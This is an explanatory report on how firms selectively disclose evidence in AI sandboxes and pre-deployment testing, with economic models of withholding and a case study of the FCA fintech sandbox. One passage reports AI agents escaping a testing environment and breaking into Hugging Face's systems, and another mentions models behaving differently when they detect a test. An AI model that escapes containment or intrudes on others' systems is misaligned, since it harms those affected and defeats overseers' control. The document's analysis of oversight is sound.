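# Selective disclosure by firms in regulator-supervised AI testing programmes

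## Supervised testing programmes and the ways a firm can shape what is seen

Selective disclosure occurs when a firm shares true information chosen to give the recipient a more favourable view than the full record would support. It matters in AI regulation because public bodies learn much of what they know about new systems from the firms that build them. Much of that information comes through two kinds of programme. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with advice or eased rules. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it. Firms mostly join by choice, and they often have a say in what the programme tests, which version of the system the testers get and which internal results the testers see.

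### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes come from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced one for financial technology firms in 2015 and opened it in 2016, and regulators elsewhere soon copied it. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a count of about 100 worldwide by 2023, in fields including driverless vehicles and legal practice. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* gives a figure of more than 60 sandboxes dealing with AI, data and technology by February 2025. The EU AI Act requires every member state to establish at least one AI sandbox. A national authority supervises the firm and gives it legal guidance, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026).

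Firms apply to join a trial, and the regulator selects among them, often with few fixed criteria. The firm then tests its product under an agreed plan while officials advise and watch. In many financial sandboxes, the tests involve real customers. When the firm leaves, an exit report describes the tests and the conclusions. In the European version, the participants draft this report jointly, as *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) notes. The firm therefore helps write a document that other regulators and companies may later rely on.

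Firms want legal certainty, money and a quicker route to market. Allen cites research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements which found that Britain's sandbox helped young firms to raise capital. The economists did not rule out that investors read admission as a "stamp of approval". If so, a firm gains from looking good in the sandbox even if nobody learns anything from the trial. Regulators want to learn how a new technology works and whether their rules fit it, and many also want a reputation for welcoming innovation. A regulator that has picked and nurtured a firm has a stake in its success, and Allen thinks this can lead the regulator to promote the firm it is supposed to supervise.

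EU sandboxes offer firms less. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), most participants get no relaxation of the law and no certificate of conformity. A firm that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but the authority may still declare that it has broken the law. A firm with a known weakness therefore has some reason to stay out, or to take part without disclosing it.

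### Pre-deployment testing agreements

A testing agreement gives an outside evaluator access to a developer's model before release, on terms the two sides settle beforehand. These agreements usually cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two government testers mentioned most often below are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

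Neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute will not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Testing in the UK is still voluntary, although the AI minister has declined to rule out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

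Governments want early warning of dangerous AI abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers get a review of their safeguards from people with national-security knowledge that a private company lacks, and the public may trust this outside check more than the company's own word.

Such a check requires a great deal from the developer. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the evaluator access (what a tester may see and use) that its testers need. They need the version of the model that the public will get and a reduced-safeguard version, with some or all refusals and filters removed, so that they can measure what the model is able to do. They also want to train the model further themselves, talk regularly with the company's evaluation staff, and see the company's internal results for calibration. Developers frequently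 supply reduced-safeguard models to the US government, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

Access also depends on how much time testers get. AISI's lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes one to two weeks from start to report. Standard testing adds manual attempts to draw out a model's abilities and takes another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, in which full teams of experts attack the model, can take several weeks. A developer that opens access ten days before launch therefore limits how deep the testing can go, whether or not it means to.

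### Why the regulator depends on the firm

The developer holds most of the evidence, because it knows its training data, its model's design and every test it has run. The regulator generally has to prove a breach, and without access to the model itself it must infer compliance from the model's behaviour on a limited set of test cases, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains. When the UK government founded its institute, it observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that no outsider could verify the results.

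Some older industries give their supervisors much more information than AI companies do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must file trial protocols and results with the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. They write that the law demands little for AI systems that a company uses only internally, and that outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. Voluntary commitments can leave companies similar discretion. One frontier developer's published safety policy commits it to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that the company decides what that information includes.

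Even if a firm discloses everything, the regulator may lack the expertise to judge it. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that national authorities under the EU AI Act have limited or no technical expertise in AI assessment, depending on the country. A regulator that gets most of its information from industry may also adopt industry's view of the world, a process Allen discusses as "cognitive capture".

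### Selective disclosure and its neighbours

Selective disclosure can mislead a regulator even if the firm never makes a false statement, such as claiming that its model passed a test it failed. An official could check every line of a submission against the firm's files, find each one accurate, and still come away with the wrong impression.

An innocent omission can look like selective disclosure. Landa-Oregi and colleagues found, from their own dealings with industry, that most AI innovators struggle to know which test suits their product, how to run it and how to read the result. A start-up that submits no fairness test may not know that such tests exist. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, but this becomes selective disclosure only if the firm knows about it and withholds that information.

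Selective testing is closely related to selective disclosure. A firm chooses which tests to run, or runs several and reports the best, so that unfavourable evidence is never produced or seen. Including selective testing, a firm has six ways to shape what is seen. The examples are invented.

- It can withhold a result. A lender gives the regulator its credit model's error rates for every age group except the over-sixties.
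- It can decline to run a test. The maker of a medical chatbot suspects that the Polish answers are poor and tests only the English ones.
- It can choose the version. A developer sends the testers a build with strict filters and releases one with looser filters a month later.
- It can choose the comparison. A recruitment company shows that its software beats tired human screeners and leaves out the cheaper program that beats both.
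- It can choose the moment. A developer opens access on Monday to a model that goes on sale on Friday.
- It can stay out or leave. An insurer withdraws from a sandbox a week before officials are due to look at its rejected claims.

The choice of test can determine whether a fault is found. The OECD reports that in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, specialist testers examined a chatbot that handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when they prompted it in Mandarin. If they had tested it only in English, their record would have been truthful but would not have shown the leak.

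The six methods also leave different traces. A withheld result usually survives in the company's files, while a test that nobody ran leaves at most a message about running it. Testers can catch a switch of version by repeating their tests on the released product, if they still have the time and the right to do so. The list of participants shows which firms stayed out but seldom why, and their absence skews what the regulator knows even when no one intends it to. Allen argues that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about firms that already comply with the law or firms that claim it does not apply to them.

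In theory, a regulator could push firms to disclose by treating silence as bad news, a process economists call unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews research which finds that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that sellers delay or bury unfavourable facts.

### Legitimate reasons for keeping something back

Firms most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information, and the concern is legitimate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary query access can let an outsider infer features of a model, extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. In October 2026 Reuters reported, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, that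 Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Weeks earlier, both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. A third person told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

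Legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and its lawyers. In many legal systems, a firm that asks its lawyers whether a bad test result exposes it to a lawsuit can keep their advice to itself. The test result itself is generally not protected, because telling a lawyer about a fact does not make the fact privileged.

Security is one reason to withhold information that could be used to do harm, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Developers already withhold details of how they think attackers might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that misuse is a reason to publish less. The most ordinary reason for incomplete disclosure is lack of time. AISI describes rigorous testing to tight pre-release deadlines as a key challenge, and it writes and approves its experiments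 in advance so that they can start as soon as it gets access.

A firm that cites these reasons for secrecy needs a stronger justification to refuse a body that can protect the information than to refuse a journalist. Instructions for removing safeguards should stay out of a public report, but AISI handles such material under government security procedures, restricts it to named staff and uses code names for companies and tests. Spain's sandbox rules provide "permanent confidentiality" for business secrets, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*.

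In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information when evaluators work inside the company. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that no finding is left out merely because it is unfavourable, and would state whether any redaction affects the report's conclusions.

### What would count as evidence

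Firms' opportunity to shape what outsiders see is easy to document. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts the public never sees. To show that a firm used this influence strategically, there must also be evidence of a gap between what it knew and what it disclosed, one that favours the firm and that legitimate reasons do not explain.

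Suppose a developer ran twenty tests, ten of which went badly, and handed over every result except five of the bad ones. Five results left out at random would all be bad only about 1.6 per cent of the time, so a regulator who later saw the full list would have good reason to ask questions. But the firm might have withheld them out of caution. A result showing that a model can help to build a weapon is both bad for the firm and dangerous to circulate, so a purely cautious developer would also leave a one-sided gap. The regulator could distinguish caution from self-interest by checking whether the firm told a cleared recipient that the result existed, and whether it was equally careful with hazardous details that made it look good.

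Outsiders rarely see full lists of that kind, so they have to judge most cases from the programme's rules and how it was run. It helps to ask who chose the tests, who ran them, who could check them, and what happened to unfavourable results.

An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows how a firm can shape what outsiders see, although it was a private inquiry and not a government programme. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers worked to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. According to Charnock and colleagues, they also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure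 data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These terms gave the company ample room to shape the account, but showing that it did so would require a particular fact that OpenAI knew, that the terms kept out of the report, and that OpenAI had no secrecy or security reason to withhold.

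## The economics of withholding evidence from a regulator

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how people behave when they hold evidence that they can hide but cannot forge. They first found that, under certain conditions, a firm will disclose even unfavourable evidence it could withhold, because a sensible regulator assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent. Later work examines what happens when those conditions fail, as several do in AI testing programmes.

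### Why silence should unravel

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many and cannot lie about it. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer should assume the box is empty. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used the same reasoning in what he called a persuasion game, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example.

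Suppose every AI firm has tested its system and knows its safety score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe). A firm can show its true score or say nothing. The regulator treats each firm according to its estimate of the firm's score, so every firm wants that estimate to be high.

If firms' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every firm withholds its score, the regulator's best estimate for each is 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 therefore gains by disclosing. The remaining firms then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by disclosing too. The average among firms still withholding falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and so on until only a firm with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

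Suppose scores are spread evenly from zero upwards, and firms scoring below some cut-off t stay silent. Their average score is t/2, so the regulator rates each of them at t/2. A firm just below the cut-off could get almost t by disclosing its score, so it will disclose, and no cut-off above zero can last. Milgrom's proof does not need evenly spread scores. No firm accepts a rating below its true score, because it can always disclose that score, and a rational regulator's ratings are right on average. Any overrating would therefore push the average too high, so every firm must be rated at its true score.

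This reasoning requires the regulator to know that the firm has evidence and to be sceptical enough to read silence as the worst possible news. It also requires that disclosure costs the firm nothing. Milgrom acknowledged that he was making a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The easiest of these conditions to relax is that disclosure has no cost. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a course at Stanford University, sets out the standard model, in which a firm discloses only if the improvement in its rating exceeds the cost c of disclosing. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, silent firms are rated at their average, T/2, where T is the cut-off for disclosure. The firm at the cut-off satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If a test report would expose a trade secret worth 0.1 on the regulator's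 scale, every firm scoring below 0.2 withholds its results. If the secret is worth 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. Every silent firm in this model could truthfully cite its trade secrets, but the missing results are still the worst ones. A regulator that can keep the report confidential lowers the cost, so more firms with poor results disclose them.

### When the firm may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Similarly, a regulator cannot tell a start-up that never tested its system for bias from one that tested it and withheld the result.

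Let q be the share of firms that hold evidence. The remaining share, 1 − q, know nothing about their own scores, which average 0.5. Suppose again that firms with evidence stay silent if their score is below t. They make up a share qt of all firms, and their average score is t/2. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it gives every silent firm the weighted average of both:

[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

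A firm exactly at the cut-off gets t if it speaks and this average if it does not. If the average were higher than t, the firm would prefer silence, and so would some firms just above it. If the average were lower, firms just below the cut-off would speak. The cut-off therefore settles where the average equals t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

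t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

If three-quarters of firms hold evidence (q = 0.75), the threshold score is t = (√0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. Firms with evidence of a score below one-third hide it, and they make up 0.75 × 1/3, or 25 per cent, of all firms. If q = 0.96, then t = (√0.04 − 0.04)/0.96 = 1/6, and 16 per cent of all firms hide their evidence. The table adds a lower and a higher value of q.

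| Firms that hold evidence | Cut-off score | Firms hiding bad news (share of all firms) | Silent firms (share of all firms) | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 16% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Concealment peaks at a quarter of all firms when q, the share of firms holding evidence, is 0.75, and falls slowly as q rises further. Even when 99 per cent of firms hold evidence, 9 per cent of all firms successfully hide it, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from the 1 per cent with nothing to show. The regulator's ratings in this model are correct on average, but they are too low for untested firms. At q = 0.75, the regulator rates these firms at one-third, although their true average is 0.5.

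The freedom to withhold test results can also change what firms build. Suppose a firm can choose between a cautious design that is certain to score 0.5 and a risky one that is equally likely to score 0 or 0.9. The risky design has a lower average score, 0.45. But if the regulator rates firms that disclose nothing at one-third, the firm can hide a 0 and disclose a 0.9. The risky design then earns an average rating of 0.62, so the firm will choose it.

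A regulator can reduce concealment by finding out whether evidence exists, even before it learns what the evidence shows. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that the cut-off for how good news must be before a firm discloses it falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. For an AI regulator, asking whether a firm has run a test can be almost as useful as asking for the result, provided that someone can check the answer.

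The timing of a disclosure can also reveal that a firm has been withholding evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that managers have probably been withholding information if they release it only after investors discover bad news, to show that matters are less bad than feared. Suppose a firm has withheld a score of 0.25 and a leak then leads the regulator to expect 0.1. The firm now gains by disclosing its score, and the date on the file shows how long the firm had it.

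### Testing until something passes

Instead of hiding a bad result, a firm can keep testing until it has a good one to show. Suppose a dangerous system passes a certain test with probability 0.3, and each run is independent. Over five runs, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The firm can then submit a genuine pass.

The regulator can correct for selective disclosure if it knows how many tests the firm ran. Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3, and the regulator initially considers the two equally likely. If the firm ran only one test, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe to 75 per cent. If the regulator knows that the firm ran five tests and was free to submit only the best result, a pass raises it to only about 55 per cent, because nearly all safe systems and most dangerous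 ones would pass at least once.

If the firm could have submitted all five results but sent only one, then by the unravelling argument the regulator should count the other four as failures. A dangerous system is about 800 times as likely as a safe one to produce one pass and four failures. The regulator could also demand all five results and require at least three passes. About 99 per cent of safe systems would meet that standard, compared with 16 per cent of dangerous ones.

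A regulator that does not know how many tests a firm ran cannot correct for selective disclosure. A certificate is good evidence if the firm ran one test, but nearly worthless if it ran twenty, because even a dangerous system almost always passes at least one test in twenty. If the regulator gives every certificate the same intermediate weight, it underrates firms that tested once and overrates firms that tested twenty times.

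The figure of 0.83 also assumes that the runs are independent. If a firm repeats the same benchmark on the same model, it will often find the same weaknesses, so five runs give it far fewer than five independent chances. It gains more by changing the prompts, the grading method or the model version between runs.

Milgrom studied a buyer who has time for only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. That inference works because the buyer knows how many items there are. Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, a model in which the buyer cannot verify that number. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes such a model, in which a sender can drop any part of a dataset before passing it to a receiver who does not know how large it originally was.

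A firm that chooses which test results to submit can make a dangerous system look safe by including some failures. Suppose a safe system passes 90% of tests and a dangerous one passes 30%. After testing a dangerous system 100 times, the firm can expect about 30 passes and 70 failures. It can then submit 27 passes and three failures, the expected result of 30 tests on a safe system. But it probably won't have enough passes to imitate a longer record. If the regulator knows that the firm could afford at most 100 tests, it can trust a submission of 36 passes and four failures, because a dangerous system would need unusual luck to pass 36 times.

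Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, found that a biased researcher is strictly worse off when the recipient can't see how much research was done. A sceptical recipient expects a certain amount and assumes that any missing results were unfavourable, so the researcher has to do more research than if the recipient could watch, and in equilibrium discloses all of it. The extra research may benefit society, which is why Henry finds that compulsory disclosure can do harm. This result depends on the recipient having a good idea of how much research is worthwhile for the researcher. An AI regulator may find that hard to judge, since a developer can run anything from a handful of evaluations to many thousands before a release.

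Selected data can be more informative than random data. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large pool with the same number drawn at random, and finds that the shape of the data's distribution determines which set is more informative. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* illustrates the choice with an examiner who must decide whether to ask random questions or let the candidate pick from a longer list.

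Suppose a test score equals the system's true quality plus random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five scores overstates quality by 1.16 points on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.67 points. A regulator that subtracts 1.16 therefore gets a more accurate estimate than one random score would provide. In the pass-or-fail example, selection makes the regulator's decisions worse. If it approves every system with a pass to show and rejects the rest, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time when it sees a single run and 42 per cent of the time when it sees the best of five. Even with bell-curve errors, the regulator must know how many scores the firm chose from, because the best of twenty overstates quality by 1.87 points on average.

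### Choosing not to find out

Compulsory disclosure, the obvious remedy for concealment, can lead a firm not to run the test, since it cannot be made to disclose what it does not know. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed this with a model in which each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and consumers cannot see whether it has done so.

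Compulsory disclosure can remove a firm's incentive to test. With the safety scores used above and q = 0.75, the regulator rates a silent firm at one-third when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that tests will disclose any score above that and hide the rest, so its rating averages 0.56, about 0.22 more than if it had not tested. If disclosure is compulsory and well enforced, the regulator concludes that a silent firm has not tested and rates it at 0.5. A firm that tests receives its true score, which also averages 0.5. It gains nothing on average from testing, so even a small cost is enough to deter it.

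In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm under mandatory disclosure still gains from knowing its risks, because it can set its price accordingly. But it gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms investigate. They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they already have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news, which firms willingly share. The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because consumers are then compensated for any harm and firms build the risks they know about into their prices.

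Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had taken a more favourable view of compulsory disclosure. In that model, sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, because they profit from good news and can withhold bad news, and compulsory disclosure is socially desirable. The resulting drop in investigation is no loss if the seller would only have learned sooner what the buyer would have learned anyway. A safety test is usually more valuable, since a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it.

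*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies the case for compulsory disclosure, which no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more about their assets than outsiders do even before they investigate. AI developers are usually in that position, because the engineers who built a system often suspect where it is weak. A firm that suspects bad results has the most reason not to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that when firms have such suspicions, buyers should treat a decision not to investigate as a bad sign.

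Polinsky and Shavell write that compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage testing if the government could control exactly what firms investigate. But actual testing rules leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule that required AI developers to test for one kind of failure would likewise not require them to look for others.

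Heavier penalties may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must compensate buyers if they are found to have withheld an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of detection rises, sellers disclose less often. This may be partly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who stays silent. A fine paid to the state would not give buyers that protection, so the result may not carry over to AI regulators. The law could also reward disclosure, for example with leniency for firms that report their own failures.

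### Whether people behave as the models predict

The models assume that recipients draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not shown. Participants earned cash based on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed, to check whether senders anticipated what receivers would do.

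Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about receivers' actions were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Disclosure therefore failed to unravel completely partly because senders correctly expected to benefit from withholding information.

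A little too much trust is enough to produce this result. In the model in which every firm holds evidence, suppose the regulator rates silent firms at 0.4 when it should rate them at zero. All firms below 0.4 now stay silent, and their true average is 0.2. The regulator therefore overrates them by 0.2 on average until it learns how their products turned out. The experiment does not show how trained officials would behave, and they may be warier than laboratory participants. But officials seldom get quick feedback, and may learn only years later, if ever, that a silent firm's product was unsafe.

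Field evidence suggests that too much scepticism would also be a mistake. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A developer with an excellent reputation might skip a testing programme for a similar reason.

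The basic models cannot explain why some managers volunteer bad news. Smith points out that these models assume managers care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late.

### What to expect of a voluntary programme

A firm can keep its evidence from a voluntary programme by never joining. If joining would reveal its score, staying out is equivalent to silence in Dye's model. Here q is the share of firms that know their score and have no innocent reason to stay out. That share is probably low in many programmes, since firms also stay out because they lack staff or time. At q = 0.36, 80 per cent of firms stay out, but only a fifth of those do so to hide a low score, so absence reveals little about any particular firm. However, the firms that join average 0.72, compared with 0.5 for the whole industry,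 so a regulator that judges the industry by its participants will think it much safer than it is.

Leaving the programme should be a stronger warning. Suppose that every participant learns its score from its own rehearsals shortly before the official test, and that 4 per cent would leave at that point for innocent reasons, such as running out of money (q = 0.96 in the table). About 20 per cent of participants then leave, and four out of five of them are hiding a bad score. The regulator can infer this only if it records who left and when, and has some idea of how many firms would have left anyway.

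Strict disclosure duties inside a programme may lead firms to select their evidence before they join instead. A firm that must hand over every result from inside the programme can test in private first and apply only if the results are favourable. It can also join without having looked for the faults it suspects. To prevent this, a regulator has to ask about tests done before the application and have some way to check the answers.

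Firms also need something to gain from a good rating. A developer with excellent results gains little directly from showing them to the UK AI Security Institute, which does not certify systems. If investors reward a firm just for being admitted to a sandbox, the firm gets much of its reward before anyone sees a result and has less reason to reveal one later. A regulator could press firms to take part by treating those that stay out more harshly, but participation would then not really be voluntary.

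Repeated dealings should make firms more candid. A large developer that submits each new model to the same institute can lose its credibility if a hidden result comes to light, while a start-up that passes through a sandbox once has less to lose. But the large developer also has more bargaining power, because it may withhold its next model from an institute that offends it.

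## The UK Financial Conduct Authority's fintech sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, has run its sandbox for ten years. It has published its procedures in detail, and a researcher at Utrecht University has asked firms why they join. The procedures let firms control much of each test, but it is much harder to establish how firms use that control.

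### From application to final report

A firm applies through an online form, in which it designs most of its own test. In its application guide, the FCA asks for a hypothesis, the expected results, something to compare them with and measures of success. The firm also sets out the risks, the safeguards and a plan for winding the test down early. The FCA limits the size of the test and wants statistically relevant data from it, but firms find the customers themselves, according to its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*. The application guide mentions existing waiting lists as one source. People on a waiting list may well like the product more than the general public would, so even an honest test could make it look better than it is.

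The FCA counts earlier testing in an applicant's favour and "little to no testing" against it, but no question in the guide asks for a list of those earlier tests or their results. A firm could try its product on five groups of customers in private, then propose a sandbox test with the group that did best, without putting anything false on its form.

Staff take two to three weeks to decide whether an application should go forward, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. A panel of senior officials then takes another eight to twelve weeks and will probably ask for more information. Places have become much harder to get. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, or about a third. In 2025 it accepted 13 per cent, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which works out at about a dozen firms.

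An accepted firm has around four weeks to prepare its test with the help of a case officer. If the product involves a regulated activity and the firm has no licence, the firm must apply for a restricted authorisation that covers only what the test requires. The FCA can also give guidance, waive some of its own rules or issue a "no enforcement action" letter, similar to the no-action letter that the US consumer finance bureau gave the lender Upstart. *Regulatory Sandbox*, published by the FCA, explains that the FCA's letter lasts only as long as the test and does not protect the firm from claims by its customers.

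Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, the FCA's version of an exit report, with its results and the main lessons. If the test succeeded, the firm can apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted. It therefore reports its own results to the FCA at about the same time as it asks the FCA for broader permission.

The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts and a few case studies. Its procedure does not provide for publishing the final reports, whereas the data-protection regulators in Britain and Norway publish theirs. The FCA also promises to keep a firm's proposal confidential. This makes it less risky for a firm to be frank about trade secrets, but it also prevents customers, competitors and researchers from noticing what the firm left out.

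At first, firms entered the sandbox in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. The FCA later began accepting applications all year round, as an official review of British fintech had recommended, King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. It now plans to use cohorts more often because they produce comparable evidence. It has begun with firms testing stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Cohorts could also make selective disclosure harder. If six firms test similar products at once, the FCA can ask all six for the same figure and see which firms do not supply it.

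### What the FCA sees for itself

The FCA uses safeguards and its own reviews in addition to what firms tell it in writing. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes standard safeguards for every test and extra ones to suit the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee customers a full refund if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of the value, and the FCA made it hold enough capital to honour that promise. Officials also reviewed firms' technology and cyber defences before tests began.

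Some of these safeguards also produce evidence. Several firms tested "robo-advice", in which software recommends investments or ways of dealing with debt. In most cases the FCA had qualified advisers check the software's recommendations. Each correction records a mistake that the firm might have left out of a summary. The FCA did not say whether it received the corrections or only the firms' accounts of them.

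In other tests the firm controlled the comparison. One company that sent money from Britain to South Africa compared its prices with those of a range of established competitors and found that its best rates were 5 to 50 per cent cheaper than the best alternative. Nothing suggests that it picked weak competitors, but readers would need to know how it chose them to judge the result. The FCA also reported less favourable findings from this group of tests, including volatile currency values and uncertainty over how long a transfer would take.

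In its 2017 report, the FCA assessed its own programme, relying heavily on feedback from participants. Among its measures of success, it reported that three-quarters of first-cohort firms completed their tests, that roughly 90 per cent of those were heading for a wider launch, and that at least 40 per cent received investment during or after testing. A chapter on limitations covers obstacles for firms: banks that refused to open accounts, trouble finding customers, slow access to data and the difficulty of meeting licence conditions. The FCA did not discuss whether firms had given it complete information.

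Allen observes that three of the four aims the FCA judged itself against mainly benefit innovators. The FCA based its assessment of the fourth, consumer protection, partly on having worked with firms to design safeguards. This work shows effort, but the safeguards could still miss a risk that a firm never mentioned.

Nine of the 50 accepted firms never tested anything. The FCA can infer little about the product of a firm that left this sandbox, although a late departure can in theory be a sign of bad results. Firms could fail for many ordinary reasons, such as not reaching an agreement with a partner, and the FCA had watched banks turn away whole categories of applicant.

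### Whom Principle 11 binds

Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook imposes a general duty of candour on firms. A firm must deal with its regulators in an "open and cooperative way" and disclose anything about itself of which they would reasonably expect notice. If a company discovered that its advice software was steering pensioners into very risky funds, it would have to tell the FCA, even if the regulator had not asked. The duty is less clear for a smaller finding, such as slightly worse advice for one age group.

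The duty also extends beyond the product being tested. It covers a firm's unregulated activities, as Simmons & Simmons' *Regulatory notifications* points out, and takes account of other companies in the same group. According to the FCA's *Principles for Businesses* (2025), it applies to activities anywhere in the world. A firm would therefore find it hard to argue that an awkward result fell outside the duty because a sister company abroad had run the test.

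Principle 11 binds authorised firms and certain payment and electronic-money companies that the rulebook does not class as "firms". It does not bind a start-up that applies to the sandbox without authorisation or registration. Such a start-up still has a reason to be frank, because the FCA treats readiness to follow the Principles as critical when deciding whether to grant a licence. If it fails this test, it risks refusal rather than the disciplinary sanctions that an authorised firm risks by breaching the Principle.

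Most start-ups come under the disclosure duty only when they receive their restricted authorisation. By then they have run their private tests, written the application and agreed the plan, so the duty does not apply when they have the most freedom to choose their evidence. Once it applies, it covers "anything relating to the firm", which could plausibly include an old result that undermines the plan.

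Some participants may never come under the Principle 11 duty, because the sandbox also accepts technology companies that supply regulated firms and need no licence of their own. An authorised bank that tests a supplier's software does have this duty, but it can only pass on what the supplier has told it.

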